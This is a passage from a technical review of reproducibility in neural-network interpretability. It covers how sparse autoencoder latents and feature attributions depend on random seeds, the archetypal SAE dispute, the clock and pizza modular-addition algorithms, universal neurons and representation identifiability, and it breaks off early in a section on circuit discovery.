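The cosines formed two separate groups, one high and one low, so most of the other latents were not close to matching. Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some latents without a close match in the other run were still easy to interpret. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could tell with 86.5% accuracy which texts would activate it. The latent's cosine similarity with its assigned counterpart in the other run was only 0.10. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that a second run would produce the same latent.

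The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or let more latents be active at once, and rose when they trained for longer. In Pythia, it was nearly constant across the middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last one. In GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small model, the overlap was higher for SAEs on feedforward layers than for SAEs on the residual stream, but this wasn't true of Pythia. It was also higher for ReLU SAEs with the original L1 sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, which fits the 94% overlap that Leask and colleagues had found between SAEs of the same size on GPT-2.

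### Are TopK SAEs more or less consistent?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should treat consistency across seeds as a standard test of an SAE, and that a high level is achievable. Their measure is the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one pairing of n latents:

PW-MCC = (1/n) · max Σ |dᵢ · d′ⱼ|

The sum runs over the pairs, and the maximum is over all possible pairings. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia 160M scored 0.80.

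The 0.80 doesn't contradict the 42%, because the 0.80 is an average cosine and the 42% is the share of latents that pass a strict test. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary at a different site, and for each SAE design they selected the training settings that gave the highest consistency. The 0.80 is good evidence of what tuning for consistency can achieve, but weaker evidence about dictionaries tuned for something else.

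Latents that were active more often were also more consistent. Matched pairs had an average cosine of 0.51 among the rarest latents and 0.96 among the most frequent. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern, in which some latents without a counterpart were active more often than the shared ones. Song and colleagues also had a language model describe the latents in each pair and rate how similar the descriptions were. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, while those below 0.11 averaged 1.7, which supports using cosine as a proxy for similarity of meaning.

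Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent across runs than L1 SAEs, which conflicts with other results. One possible reason for the conflict is latents that rarely activate. A latent that never activates gets no gradient, so its direction stays where it was, and nothing makes it match a direction in another run. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the L1 SAEs had more latents in the group that activated least often, which lowered their average consistency. According to *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), Paulo and Belrose also suggested that inactive latents partly explain such conflicts.

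In the published version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose (2026) add a reason to expect TopK to be less consistent. TopK is discontinuous, since a tiny change in the activation can replace one latent in the top k with another. This may give training more places to get stuck.

A later comparison on GPT-2 supports Paulo and Belrose. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. All the SAEs below have 16,384 latents:

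| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

At a similar number of active latents, L1 is much more stable than TopK but reconstructs the activations less well. The autoencoders in the second and third rows explain nearly the same variance, and L1 is still more stable, although it uses almost three times as many active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that reactivates inactive latents, which may be why L1 did better here than in the experiments of Song and colleagues. They didn't test that explanation.

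### Which latents recur

Overall percentages don't tell an analyst whether to trust a particular latent. For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, with 64 latents active per token. All of them saw the same activations in the same order. For each latent in one SAE, the reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a latent with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it:

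p = (number of SAEs with a match) / 95

A stable latent therefore recurs in at least 91 of the 95 runs, and an unstable one in at most 4. The average p was about 0.75, but relatively few latents had values near the middle of the range. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor" or contain "wr", while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or topics, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 classified a balanced set of latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

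Gerasimov and colleagues next tested how much each group mattered by setting latents to zero. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on only 0.18%, so to compensate they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They measured how much variance the SAE still explained, and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token when the reduced reconstruction replaced its own activation. Removing unstable latents changed both measures only slightly, while removing far fewer stable ones worsened both much more.

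This is evidence about average importance. A latent for a rare subject can have almost no effect on the average loss and still be the one an analyst was looking for.

When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The share also varied between layers. With 16,384 latents, it was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3% at layer 10. Larger dictionaries had no consistent effect, so the lower overlap that Paulo and Belrose found in them does not hold in general. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents lowered the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

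Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the latents were stable across seeds, yet their automatic descriptions could still score well. Checking whether latents recur across seeds can therefore show that a dictionary reflects nothing the model learned, even when its descriptions score well.

### Different directions in the same space

A latent that doesn't recur need not be noise. Suppose one run learns three latents along the coordinate axes, and another learns these three:

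(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3

The three vectors each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so they span all of three-dimensional space, just as the axes do. The highest cosine similarity between any of them and any axis is 2/3, or about 0.67. The two runs therefore have no latents in common if a match requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, but share all three if the threshold is 0.6.

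The two dictionaries can have the same loss. The activation (3, 3, 0) has the values 3, 3 and 0 in the first dictionary and 4, 1 and 1 in the second. Both reconstruct it exactly, and both sets of values add up to 6, so the L1 penalty is the same. This is true of every activation that both can represent without negative values, because the second dictionary's three directions add up to (1, 1, 1), as the axes do.

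The activation (3, 3, 0) needs two active latents if the dictionary is the axes and three with the other dictionary. But (4, 1, 1) needs three with the axes and only two with the other dictionary, where its values are 3, 0 and 3. Which dictionary is better therefore depends on the data. If most activations lie along single axes, the axes are better, because writing (3, 0, 0) in the other dictionary takes a value of −1, which an SAE doesn't allow. If neither dictionary suits the activations better, the random seed determines which one the SAE learns.

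Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that GPT-2's unstable latents, whose individual directions change with the seed, cover largely the same region from run to run. Measured by effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions fills, the unstable latents filled 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable ones. The main dimensions of one run's unstable latents also approximated the unstable latents of other runs well.

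The region is large, though. An effective rank of 59% is about 450 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture 59% of the squared length of randomly oriented vectors. Some of the agreement between runs is therefore expected by chance.

A synthetic experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues gives clearer evidence for the mechanism. They built data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the subspaces they covered overlapped more than expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues present this as one way instability can arise and don't claim it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

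### The dispute over archetypal SAEs

If the seed chooses among many similarly good dictionaries, one remedy is to permit fewer of them. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require every decoder direction to be a weighted average of actual activations. If the rows of C are representative activations, the dictionary is

D = W·C

where the entries in each row of W are not negative and add up to 1. This keeps the directions inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points. For C, Fel and colleagues used 32,000 cluster centres that the k-means algorithm found in activations for ImageNet photographs. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance away from its weighted average.

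On the vision model DINOv2, the reported average cosine similarity between dictionaries from different runs was 0.927 for the relaxed version, compared with 0.542 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Both explained about 89% of the variance.

Brzozowski and Chung argue that the archetypal runs agreed because they started from the same dictionary. Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode initialises W to the identity matrix, so the initial dictionary is the first rows of C. The runs shared the same cluster centres, so their initial dictionaries were identical. The encoder weights varied, but the comparison uses only the decoder. The ordinary SAEs started from different random dictionaries.

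Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability from stabilization. Two runs are stable if they end with similar dictionaries. They stabilize if they begin with different dictionaries and grow more similar during training. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the dictionary, because running the same program twice with the same seed would also give perfect agreement. Paulo and Belrose had raised a similar concern about the Gemma Scope SAEs, whose developers told them that every SAE started from the same seed. Matches between those SAEs may partly reflect their shared start.

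To test for stabilization, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia 160M. They tracked the distance between the two dictionaries in each pair, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, averaged over latents. Archetypal SAEs with a shared start stayed at a distance of zero throughout. With random starts, the archetypal constraint slowed convergence but didn't prevent it. The distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

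They also gave the shared start to an ordinary TopK SAE. This experiment used the activations from Fel and colleagues' public example and a separate set from Pythia, and measured distance by one-to-one matching:

| Design and start | DINOv2 | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, shared | 0.068 | 0.112 |

With the same initialization, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one. It also reconstructed better, explaining 91% of the variance on Pythia, compared with 76% for the archetypal SAE.

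These small experiments used images from a single class, rabbits, and text data from one layer of one model. Brzozowski and Chung didn't vary the settings, and they note that longer training could change the ranking. Fel and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet for 50 epochs, so the constraint may help at that scale. But the objection to the original comparison doesn't depend on the new experiments. Runs that begin with identical dictionaries can't show that independent runs would converge, so I think the reported stability doesn't support the constraint itself.

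Fel and colleagues appear not to have published a reply. Brzozowski and Chung draw no conclusion about their other results. In one of these, Fel and colleagues made collages of known objects and tested whether single latents could detect each object. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE averaged 94% accuracy and the TopK SAE 81%. It is unclear whether this result carries over to language models, since Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text.

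### When every direction points towards the mean

Brzozowski and Chung also found that the cosine is misleading when the data lie far from the origin, because it measures the angle between two vectors as seen from the origin. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

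Cluster centres include the mean of the activations, so a dictionary built from them can look consistent just because all its directions point partly the same way. The average cosine between different centres in Brzozowski and Chung's work was 0.36 for Pythia and 0.30 for DINOv2, and it fell to about zero for both models after they subtracted the mean.

Fel and colleagues write that they standardized each coordinate, which would have removed the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. They recommend subtracting the mean without dividing by each coordinate's standard deviation, because dividing would make the result depend on the residual stream's axes. Their point about the shared start holds with or without this correction.

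### Why the objective leaves the dictionary open

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the non-convex loss, since different initializations can lead to different local optima. It is also unclear whether a single best dictionary even exists.

Older work on sparse coding gives conditions under which the solution is unique. One condition uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if the spark is greater than 2k, no activation can be written exactly in two different ways with k latents or fewer. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so a dictionary with three latents in one plane has a spark of at most 3, and the condition fails whenever k is 2 or more. The synthetic data of Gerasimov and colleagues have 20 features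 in one plane and 8 features active at a time, so the condition requires a spark above 16, but the spark is at most 3.

A dictionary can guarantee unique codes without being unique itself. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that gives conditions under which the dictionary is also unique, apart from the order and scale of its latents. If two dictionaries both guarantee unique codes and reconstruct the data exactly with k latents per example, and the data cover enough combinations of latents, then the two must match in this sense. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards these conditions.

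The theorem's data requirement is enormous. For a dictionary of size m, it uses a suitable set of

k · C(m, k)²

examples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m. With 16 latents and k = 3, this is 940,800. In a synthetic test of that size, Song and colleagues recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97 from only 50,000 examples, so the theorem asks for more than is necessary. But with 16,384 latents and k = 64, as in the GPT-2 experiments, the number exceeds 10³⁰⁰. Real SAEs don't reconstruct exactly either. The theorem shows that a unique dictionary is possible in principle, and gives no guarantee for the SAEs that people train.

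For separate runs to agree closely, the dictionary also has to be the right size. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features, its best-matching latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features, yet two such SAEs scored 0.77 against each other because their spare latents had learned different directions. Low agreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that the runs missed the true features.

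*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds two doubts about applying the theory. First, researchers know little about whether real SAE dictionaries satisfy conditions of this type. Second, finding the sparse code for an activation is hard even when the dictionary is known. The SAE's encoder is little more than one linear map, so it is probably too simple to compute the solutions that the theorems are about.

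Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, attribute the dependence on seeds to the SAE's training objective, which rewards sparse reconstruction of one layer's activations but doesn't account for how later layers use them. In the three-dimensional example, the next layer might read exactly along the coordinate axes, but the SAE's loss would be the same. They conclude that better tuning can't remove the dependence.

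Dhor and Chen instead propose studying a linear approximation of how activations change from one layer to the next. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain special directions, don't depend on the choice of coordinates, and they prove that one can estimate these eigenvalues from enough data. But on a well-studied language task, the associated directions were worse than principal components at predicting the effects of ablations. They offer the eigenvalues as a fingerprint of a model, not as a readable list of its concepts.

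### Pooling several runs

An analyst who trains several SAEs can combine their latents into one dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs and removed near-duplicates, using the same cosine threshold of 0.7. They kept the 16,384 latents that recurred most often and trained the resulting SAE for another 2 million tokens. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. On standard benchmarks, it was slightly better at detecting concepts with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656) and its automatic descriptions were more accurate (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests that intervene on concepts.

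Other ways to reduce seed dependence worsen reconstruction more. L1 SAEs explained less variance for the same number of active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving more weight in the loss to directions in which the activations vary little, which made the latents more stable but reconstruction substantially worse.

Pooling selects whole latents instead of blending them, so it avoids the mistake of averaging answers that are each valid alone. However, it favors latents that recur across runs. If every run picks different directions within a shared plane, none of those directions recurs often, and the pooled dictionary may leave out the plane altogether. The extra training moved some latents back towards directions that recur less often, which hints that pooling had left out something useful. When runs share a subspace but pick different directions within it, an analyst can report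 the subspace instead of any one run's directions.

Barez and colleagues recommend that studies report stability across seeds and the share of inactive latents alongside reconstruction loss, and present a dictionary as one valid approximation among several. For a claim about a single latent, the most informative figure is the number of runs that contain it. A latent found in 9 of 10 runs is a much better candidate for something the model represents than one found in a single run, even if both have equally clear descriptions.

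## Random seeds in the training of the model being explained

Changing an SAE's seed changes the description of one fixed network, whereas changing the seed used to train the network produces a second model. The two models may match on all the test data and still compute different functions, so differing explanations of them may both be correct.

Suppose a hospital records each patient's temperature with an ear thermometer and a forehead thermometer, and the two readings agree for every patient in the data. One training run might produce a model that uses only the ear reading, and another a model that uses only the forehead reading, with identical test results. An attribution method that credits the ear reading in the first model and the forehead reading in the second is right, and a method that gives the same answer for both is wrong about at least one of them. The difference matters if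 a patient's forehead thermometer is broken, because the faulty reading would affect only the second model.

### Same labels, different gradients

Srinivas's pair of functions agreed at every whole number and had opposite slopes there. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, similarly prove that two binary classifiers can give the same label to every input and have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. The proof starts from any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function g. It adds a constant to g where the label should be positive and subtracts one where it should be negative, with the constants large enough to give the score the right sign. Adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, so the new classifier has the gradients of g except close to the boundary between the classes.

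For example, suppose the label is positive when x₁ is above 0. One classifier uses x₁ as its score. Another uses sin(x₂) + 2 when x₁ is positive and sin(x₂) − 2 when it is negative, with a steep join in between. The sine stays between −1 and 1, so both classifiers give the same labels. Away from the join, the gradient of the first classifier's score points along x₁, and the gradient of the second's points along x₂. The second gradient correctly shows that the score varies with x₂, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what determines the label.

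To see how much gradients differ in practice, Black and colleagues trained 500 networks with different seeds on each of five tables of financial or medical data. They compared the five features with the largest gradients for the same person in different models. As a baseline, they also compared these top five features between different people in the same model.

| Data set | Overlap, same case in different models | Overlap, different cases in one model |
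|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 12% | 14% |
| German Credit | 27% | 20% |
| Warfarin | 67% | 37% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 76% | 55% |
| Adult | 83% | 46% |

On German Credit, a data set with only 800 records, two models shared on average little more than one of their top five features. The predictions were unstable too, since 57% of the test cases got conflicting labels from at least two of the 24 models compared. On Adult, where only 9% of cases got conflicting labels, the explanations were much more consistent.

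Averaging the gradients of several models made the results agree better. The average is a sound explanation if the models make predictions together as a group. In the hospital example, it would give each thermometer half the credit, which describes the group correctly but not either model on its own.

### Early tests on text and loan decisions

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, ran a similar test on classifiers built from four pretrained language encoders, including BERT, with four data sets of headlines, film reviews and biographies. Both models in each pair started from the same encoder, and only the layers added on top had different starting weights. For inputs that both models classified alike, the researchers compared each model's top 25% of tokens, dividing the number of tokens in both lists by the number in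 at least one list.

They also compared each trained model with an "untrained" one. The averages over all 16 combinations of encoder and data set were:

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

A score of 56% means that if each list has 25 tokens, the lists share about 18. The second column shows that under three of the methods, trained models were hardly more similar to each other than to an untrained one. Much of the similarity to the untrained model may come from the encoder, because the untrained model kept the trained encoder and had random weights only in its top layers.

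Zafar and colleagues call the two trained models functionally equivalent and treat the test as a check of implementation invariance. But the models in each pair agreed on most test labels, not on every output, so the differing token lists don't prove that the methods violated that axiom. They do show that a user can't expect the same explanations after retraining a classifier.

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel ran a more controlled study on credit and insurance data in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (NeurIPS 2022). For each of three data sets, they trained 100 networks that differed only in their seed and computed Shapley values for 1,000 people. They used the same random samples for every model, so any difference in the values had to come from the models.

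The three most important features, with their signs, differed in 36% to 72% of model pairs, depending on the data set and the baseline. In 0.2% to 7.9% of pairs, a top-three feature raised someone's risk in one model and lowered it in the other. Such reversals were much more common when the models also differed in type and training settings, occurring in 7% to 47% of pairs among the best 3% of 1,224 such models.

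Looking for people about whom the models disagree is not a reliable way to find unstable explanations. In two of the data sets, disagreement in predictions had almost no correlation with disagreement in explanations, and in the third the correlation was weak to moderate. Brunet and colleagues explain this by noting that a prediction depends on the function's value at one point, while an explanation depends on its shape around that point. They also prove that in linear models, correlated features allow a wider range of weights at nearly the same error, a milder form of the thermometer problem.

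### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks can also use the same inputs in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that had learned addition modulo 59, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 59. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

The paper describes two algorithms. Both place each number at an angle on a circle, as on a clock face, where 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. To compute 10 + 3, the "clock" algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle at 15°, and doubles that angle to get 30°. For 6 + 7, the average lies at 195°, which doubles to 390°, or 1 o'clock.

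The pizza algorithm has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle, which has no angle. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. The weakness also leaves a trace in the outputs, because the score for the right answer c shrinks as the two numbers move apart:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

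Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with fixed, uniform attention. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. In a network with ordinary learned attention, the score for the right answer depended much less on the distance between the numbers, as the clock formula predicts.

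Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of learned attention and found a sharp transition, with networks learning the pizza algorithm below it and the clock algorithm above it, so the seed was not the main cause of this difference. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged their numbers in circles, which both algorithms require, so the two together cover a minority of the runs.

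McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed that the two algorithms are really different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe both as versions of one procedure modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer to a set of similar candidates, and together the groups single out one. They compare clocks and pizzas to two programs that run the same search with different data structures.

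In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined each group's inputs to the ReLU. In both networks, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a filled disc. The pizza algorithm adds two points on a circle, which produces a disc, while the clock algorithm should produce a ring. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

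This is strong evidence that the two networks share an early representation. The outputs that Zhong and colleagues measured still differ, so the networks may process the same disc differently afterwards. Whether they "learned the same algorithm" depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm, so researchers who report universality have to say which details they are ignoring.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

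Researchers usually can't write down the whole algorithm a language model uses, but they can check whether its parts recur across seeds. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed. They recorded every feedforward neuron's activation on 100 million tokens and found its most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other models. To allow for chance, they subtracted the best correlation they found after randomly rotating the other model's layer. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference, averaged over the other models, exceeded 0.5.

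In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary, but a neuron with a close match in one model generally had one in all the others. The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some responded to a particular letter, some to a comma just before the current token, and some to medical text.

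*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and increased in number, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them raised the loss significantly, so they contribute to the models' predictions.

These figures are for single neurons. The other 95% or more of neurons could still carry the same information in every model, spread over different combinations of neurons. An analyst who finds a neuron for some concept in one model is therefore unlikely to find a matching neuron in another, but might find a matching direction.

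### Unrelated frames in the middle of the network

Even directions must be translated between models. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer transformers with 125 million parameters on about 8.9 billion tokens of web text. These models predict the next token by comparing their final residual vector with one direction per vocabulary token. Oskin calls these directions the read-out and asks where earlier layers write relative to them.

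For most of the network's depth, the attention and feedforward layers wrote almost at right angles to the final prediction. The attention contributions stayed 75° to 96° away from it at every layer, and the feedforward contributions turned towards it only over the last four layers. On average, the model's final answer became the top-ranked prediction at layer 9 and stayed there.

Oskin's explanation is that attention would blur half-formed predictions, because it averages information from different tokens. To test this, Oskin took the vectors that attention averages and rotated them 10° towards the read-out. This raised the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each token kept its own rotated vector instead of an average, the ratio fell to 1.05.

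Oskin then took two models trained from different seeds, aligned them by their read-outs, and compared their concept frames, the sets of directions that represent concepts in the middle layers. The read-outs matched well, with an R² of 0.81. The concept frames were 89.7° apart on average, about the same as the 91.4° for random orientations, while repeated measurements within one model differed by only about 20°. So if an analyst finds a direction for French in the middle of one model, the same direction in the other probably means nothing, even after the models are aligned by their read-outs.

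This comparison covers only one pair of models, and it does not show whether their concepts are arranged differently or have the same arrangement but rotated. If the arrangement is only rotated, a rotation fitted to the middle layers would make findings from one model apply to the other.

If the frame is arbitrary, it should be possible to choose it. Oskin first inserted a fixed rotation halfway through the network and trained the first half to stay at right angles to the read-out. Twenty-five runs with thirteen different rotations all reached roughly the quality of ordinary models. Then Oskin drew a random basis B for each run and added a penalty to the training loss:

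L = Σᵢ≠ⱼ Pᵢⱼ²

Here Pᵢⱼ is the correlation between coordinates i and j of a layer's normalized input, written in the basis B. The penalty is zero when the coordinates are uncorrelated, and it applies to each of the first six layers. Using correlations prevents a model from satisfying the penalty by making one direction very large, which it could do if the penalty compared the off-diagonal terms with the total size of the activations.

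Seven of eight runs trained successfully, and they adopted the chosen basis, B. The quantity the penalty targets was 3 to 28 times lower in B than in comparison bases, and the difference remained after Oskin removed the five largest directions. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was 0.265, compared with 0.266 for ordinary models. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.1 to 19.5.

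Oskin suggests that models trained in a shared basis could be compared layer by layer without any alignment. The experiments don't test this, since every run had its own basis. Such a comparison might fail because the penalty doesn't determine which concept goes on which axis. Swapping two axes or flipping one leaves the penalty unchanged, so two models with the same B could put French on different axes.

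Aligning the read-outs of the two models that Oskin compared did not align their middle layers, so the models aren't one function written in two coordinate systems either.

### What behaviour determines

Theory gives one reason why the read-outs agree better than the middle layers. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, cites work by Geoffrey Roeder and others from 2021 on when a model's behaviour determines its representation up to a linear map. For a model that ends in a softmax, the argument is short. Let f(x) be the final representation of the input and g(y) the output vector of token y, so that the token's logit is f(x)·g(y). The softmax denominator cancels when one compares two tokens:

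log[p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities on every input, then

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

Suppose both representations have d dimensions. Choose d tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, and make these vectors the columns of two matrices, L and L′. Then f(x)L = f′(x)L′, and therefore

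f(x) = f′(x)·L′L⁻¹

The matrix L′L⁻¹ is the same for every input, so the two representations differ only by an invertible linear map. Linear probes can therefore read the same concepts from both. Angles between vectors may differ, because the map need not be a rotation. The result covers only the last representation, and earlier layers can differ in ways that no linear map undoes.

The argument applies only when two models' probabilities are exactly equal. Nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee nearly equal representations, a problem that Nielsen and others studied in 2025. Suppose a model turns a single number s into the probability of "yes" with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). On four inputs, model A has s values of 10, 20, −10 and −20, and model B has 20, 10, −20 and −10. The two models' probabilities differ by less than 0.0001 on every input, because an s of 10 or −10 already puts the probability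 very close to 1 or 0. But no linear map turns B's values into A's, since it would have to halve the first and double the second. Two models can therefore have almost the same loss but order the inputs within each class differently.

Sevetlidis's criterion covers representations at any depth. A model can be written as f = c ∘ h, where h maps the input to an internal representation and c, the head, maps that representation to the output. The "fiber" of f is the set of all permitted pairs (h, c) that produce f. The model's behaviour determines a property of the representation exactly when either every pair in the fiber has that property or none does.

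Many properties fail this test because of one construction. Add an extra coordinate q(x) to the representation and let the head ignore it:

h*(x) = (h(x), q(x)), c*(u, v) = c(u)

The outputs are identical, but a probe can now recover q. Sevetlidis did this with an image classifier, where q was the image's style, such as photograph or clip art. The probe's accuracy on style rose from 67% to 100%, while none of the classifier's predictions changed. Good predictions therefore don't show that a representation has discarded irrelevant information.

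The criterion is close to a definition of identifiability, so it is mainly useful for making analysts state which alternatives they have ruled out. The linear result above rules out the ignored coordinate by assumption, because no d differences between the output vectors could be linearly independent if those vectors ignored a coordinate. Analysts can also discover that the head ignores q by observing activations and intervening on them, but this shows it only for the model they examined, not for every model that behaves like it.

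### One trained model or many

The claim "this model relies on the ear reading" is about one set of weights, so results from a model trained with a second seed can't refute it. A hospital that wants to know when its own model will fail doesn't need a more general claim. "Models trained on these records rely on the ear reading" covers every model that the training procedure might produce, and each trained model provides one observation for testing it.

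Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four things that models can share: their input-output behaviour, their algorithm, the information in their representations, and the specialised functions of individual components. Models can share one of these without sharing the next. The GPT-2 models were trained to make the same predictions but had few neurons in common.

The number of seeds depends on how strong the claim is. One model is enough to establish that an architecture can learn a certain mechanism, and one exception refutes the claim that it always does. For claims about what usually happens, suppose a finding recurs in all n independent runs. With 95% confidence, the share of runs that would lack it is below

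1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 45% for 5 runs, 26% for 10, 14% for 20 and 5% for 59, so five unanimous runs are weak evidence. Black and colleagues met the same limit with a method that takes a majority vote among several models and gives no label unless the majority is statistically significant. With five models it never gave a label, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, above their cutoff of 0.05. With ten models, it gave no label in only 3% to 6% of cases on every data set except German Credit, where it gave none in 29%.

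Adding seeds is no substitute for varying the other things a claim covers, such as the architecture or the data. Fifty runs with uniform attention might suggest that the pizza algorithm is the natural solution to modular addition, but changing the attention setting would overturn that conclusion. Claims about a task need to be tested on several architectures, and claims about an architecture on several data sets. Failed runs also limit what a study can claim. Only five of Oskin's nine ordinary runs produced a usable model, so the two-phase pattern describes only successful training runs of that architecture.

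## Analysis settings in circuit discovery

The clock and pizza algorithms appeared in separately trained networks. Analysts can also reach different accounts of a single network, because finding a circuit requires them to choose how to remove parts of the network and how to measure the effect.

### Finding a circuit

Circuit discovery treats the network as a graph. In a transformer, the nodes are usually attention heads and feedforward layers, and an edge runs from one node to another if the second reads what the first wrote to the residual stream. GPT-2 small, the usual test model in this research, has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately.

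The analyst then chooses a behaviour and a set of prompts that produce it. The most common test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue "Ann and Ben sat down, and Ben passed the salt to" with "Ann". Each prompt has a corrupted version, for example one with three unrelated names, that doesn't indicate which name comes next.

To score an edge e, the analyst runs the model on the clean prompt x but gives that edge the value it has on the corrupted prompt x′. The score is the resulting change in some measure of the output, Y:

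S(e) = Y(x, with e as on x′) − Y(x)

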